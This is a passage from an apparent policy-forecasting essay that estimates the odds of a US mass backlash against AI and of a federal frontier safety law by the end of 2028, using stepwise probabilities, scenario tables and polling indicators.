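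Forecasts of federal inaction have the best record. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave substantive federal AI legislation a 1 percent chance of passing in 2025, and Robinhood priced a similar contract, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, at one cent that December. The law against fake sexual images did not count for the contract because it restricts what people publish, not the models. Polymarket's 13 percent chance of a federal AI law in 2026 also looks sensible, since no qualifying law had passed by early December. Its 92 percent chance of a data center moratorium looks right too, because New York adopted one. These predictions were easier than Marcus's or McGuire's because they covered months instead of years, and inaction is usually more likely than action.

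### A forecast in steps

The calculation below uses three steps. Every input is a judgment, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

1. **AI becomes a leading voter issue: 40 percent.** AI passes the 5 percent test for salience. The figure is lower than Metaculus implies, because the measured share has stayed near zero while the forecasts have fallen. It is far above what past trends alone would justify, because the models are improving quickly and a presidential campaign is about to start.
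2. **A national organization forms, given step 1: 50 percent.** It must draw in newcomers, make demands about AI itself and move a major party or a government. Politicians would certainly respond to an issue that large, but they might do so without any lasting organization behind them.
3. **Congress passes a binding frontier safety law, given steps 1 and 2: 30 percent.** Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress could answer the anger with rules on jobs or data centers instead.

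The chance that all three happen is

$$0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 = 0.06.$$

Multiplying steps like this gives too low an answer if events can skip one. A national movement could form while AI remains a minor issue for most voters, as the movement against nuclear power did. With a 15 percent chance of that in the cases where step 1 fails, the probability of a mass backlash is

$$0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.15 = 0.29.$$

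A safety law could also pass without a backlash. Some companies want one, a draft House bill already included audits, and both parties worry about hacking. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act without a movement, when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. If the chance of a law without a backlash is 20 percent, the total is

$$0.29 \times 0.30 + 0.71 \times 0.20 \approx 0.23.$$

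On these numbers, a backlash would make a law more likely, but if a law does pass, it will probably pass without a backlash. Safety advocates who put all their effort into building a movement would be neglecting the more likely way for a law to pass.

The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of becoming a leading issue, and organization is 35 percent likely if it does and 8 percent likely if it doesn't. The chance of a mass backlash is then 13 percent. If those three inputs are instead 60, 65 and 25 percent, the chance is 49 percent.

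News would also change the estimate. The next table has separate entries for a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment that people blame on AI and for a major accident with many identifiable victims and one company at fault.

| Percent chance by the end of 2028 | Current estimate | If unemployment rises | If a major accident occurs | If neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a leading issue | 40 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
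| National organization if it does | 50 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| National organization if it does not | 15 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| **Mass backlash** | **29** | **48** | **44** | **22** |
| Safety law if there is a backlash | 30 | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| Safety law if there is not | 20 | 15 | 35 | 17 |
| **Federal safety law** | **23** | **22** | **42** | **19** |

Unemployment would strengthen the backlash more than an accident would, but an accident would do far more to advance safety law. People who had lost work would ask Congress for income and job protection, delaying any bill on testing models. Testing would be the obvious response to an accident, provided somebody had already drafted a bill.

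The current estimate assumes a 15 percent chance of each event and ignores the small chance of both. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050. They also gave a 25 percent chance of this happening by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all, which would make the overall chance about 16 percent. The end of 2028 is sooner, but a much smaller accident could still frighten people, as Three Mile Island did. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 6 percent chance that employment in finance and professional services would fall by more than 1 percent in any month before 2030. A general recession in which employers blame AI is more likely than such a sudden drop.

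### Four outcomes for 2028

| Outcome at the end of 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A mass backlash against AI, and a binding federal safety law | 9 percent |
| A mass backlash against AI, but no such law | 20 percent |
| A backlash confined to data centers | 46 percent |
| Opposition fades, including opposition to data centers | 25 percent |

In the most likely outcome, residents' groups stay active in most states, and governors and legislatures restrict construction. AI companies pay more for power and build in fewer places, but the public makes few organized demands about their models. The national halt proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has perhaps a 3 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2028. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) explains that it would stop upgrades to existing data centers as well as new construction,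 which would hurt far more businesses than a local ban does.

Opposition to data centers could fade if people got used to them, if developers paid for their own power lines, or if an investment bust ended the building boom. A bust might instead increase opposition in towns that had given tax breaks for buildings left half-finished, but residents there would have no new construction to block.

A safety law could still pass in either of the last two outcomes. Together they account for 14 of the 23 percentage points in the estimate for such a law.

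### Signs that should change the estimate

General polls about whether AI is good or bad have moved little since 2023. Workers' fear for their own jobs is a better indicator, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that it rose seven points in a year. Another better indicator is whether voters can tell the parties apart on AI. Pew Research Center found in July 2026 that half of adults agreed with neither party.

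| Indicator | Latest value | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who name AI or technology as the top problem (Gallup) | Under 0.5 percent | 5 percent or more in three surveys running | Still under 1 percent at the end of 2027 |
| Workers who fear technology will make their job obsolete (Saad) | 27 percent | 40 percent or more | 20 percent or less |
| National unemployment | Little visible effect from AI by May 2026 | Up one point in a year, with large employers citing AI | No rise by the end of 2027 |
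| Adults who agree with neither party on AI (Pew Research Center) | 51 percent | Under 35 percent | Still over 50 percent in mid-2028 |
| Largest American protest about AI itself | No mass protest so far | 50,000 people or more | Still under 2,000 at the end of 2027 |
| Statewide data center coalitions that also demand rules on models or jobs | No reliable count | Ten or more states | None by the end of 2027 |

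The first indicator should count most. If more than 5 percent of respondents name AI in Gallup's open question, step 1 has happened and the estimate rises from 29 to 50 percent. If it becomes clear that this won't happen before the end of 2028, the estimate falls to 15 percent. The last indicator could change sooner than any poll, because the coalitions already have members, lawyers and a record of winning. If they began asking legislators for model testing as well as quieter cooling fans, a national movement could start with their existing members.
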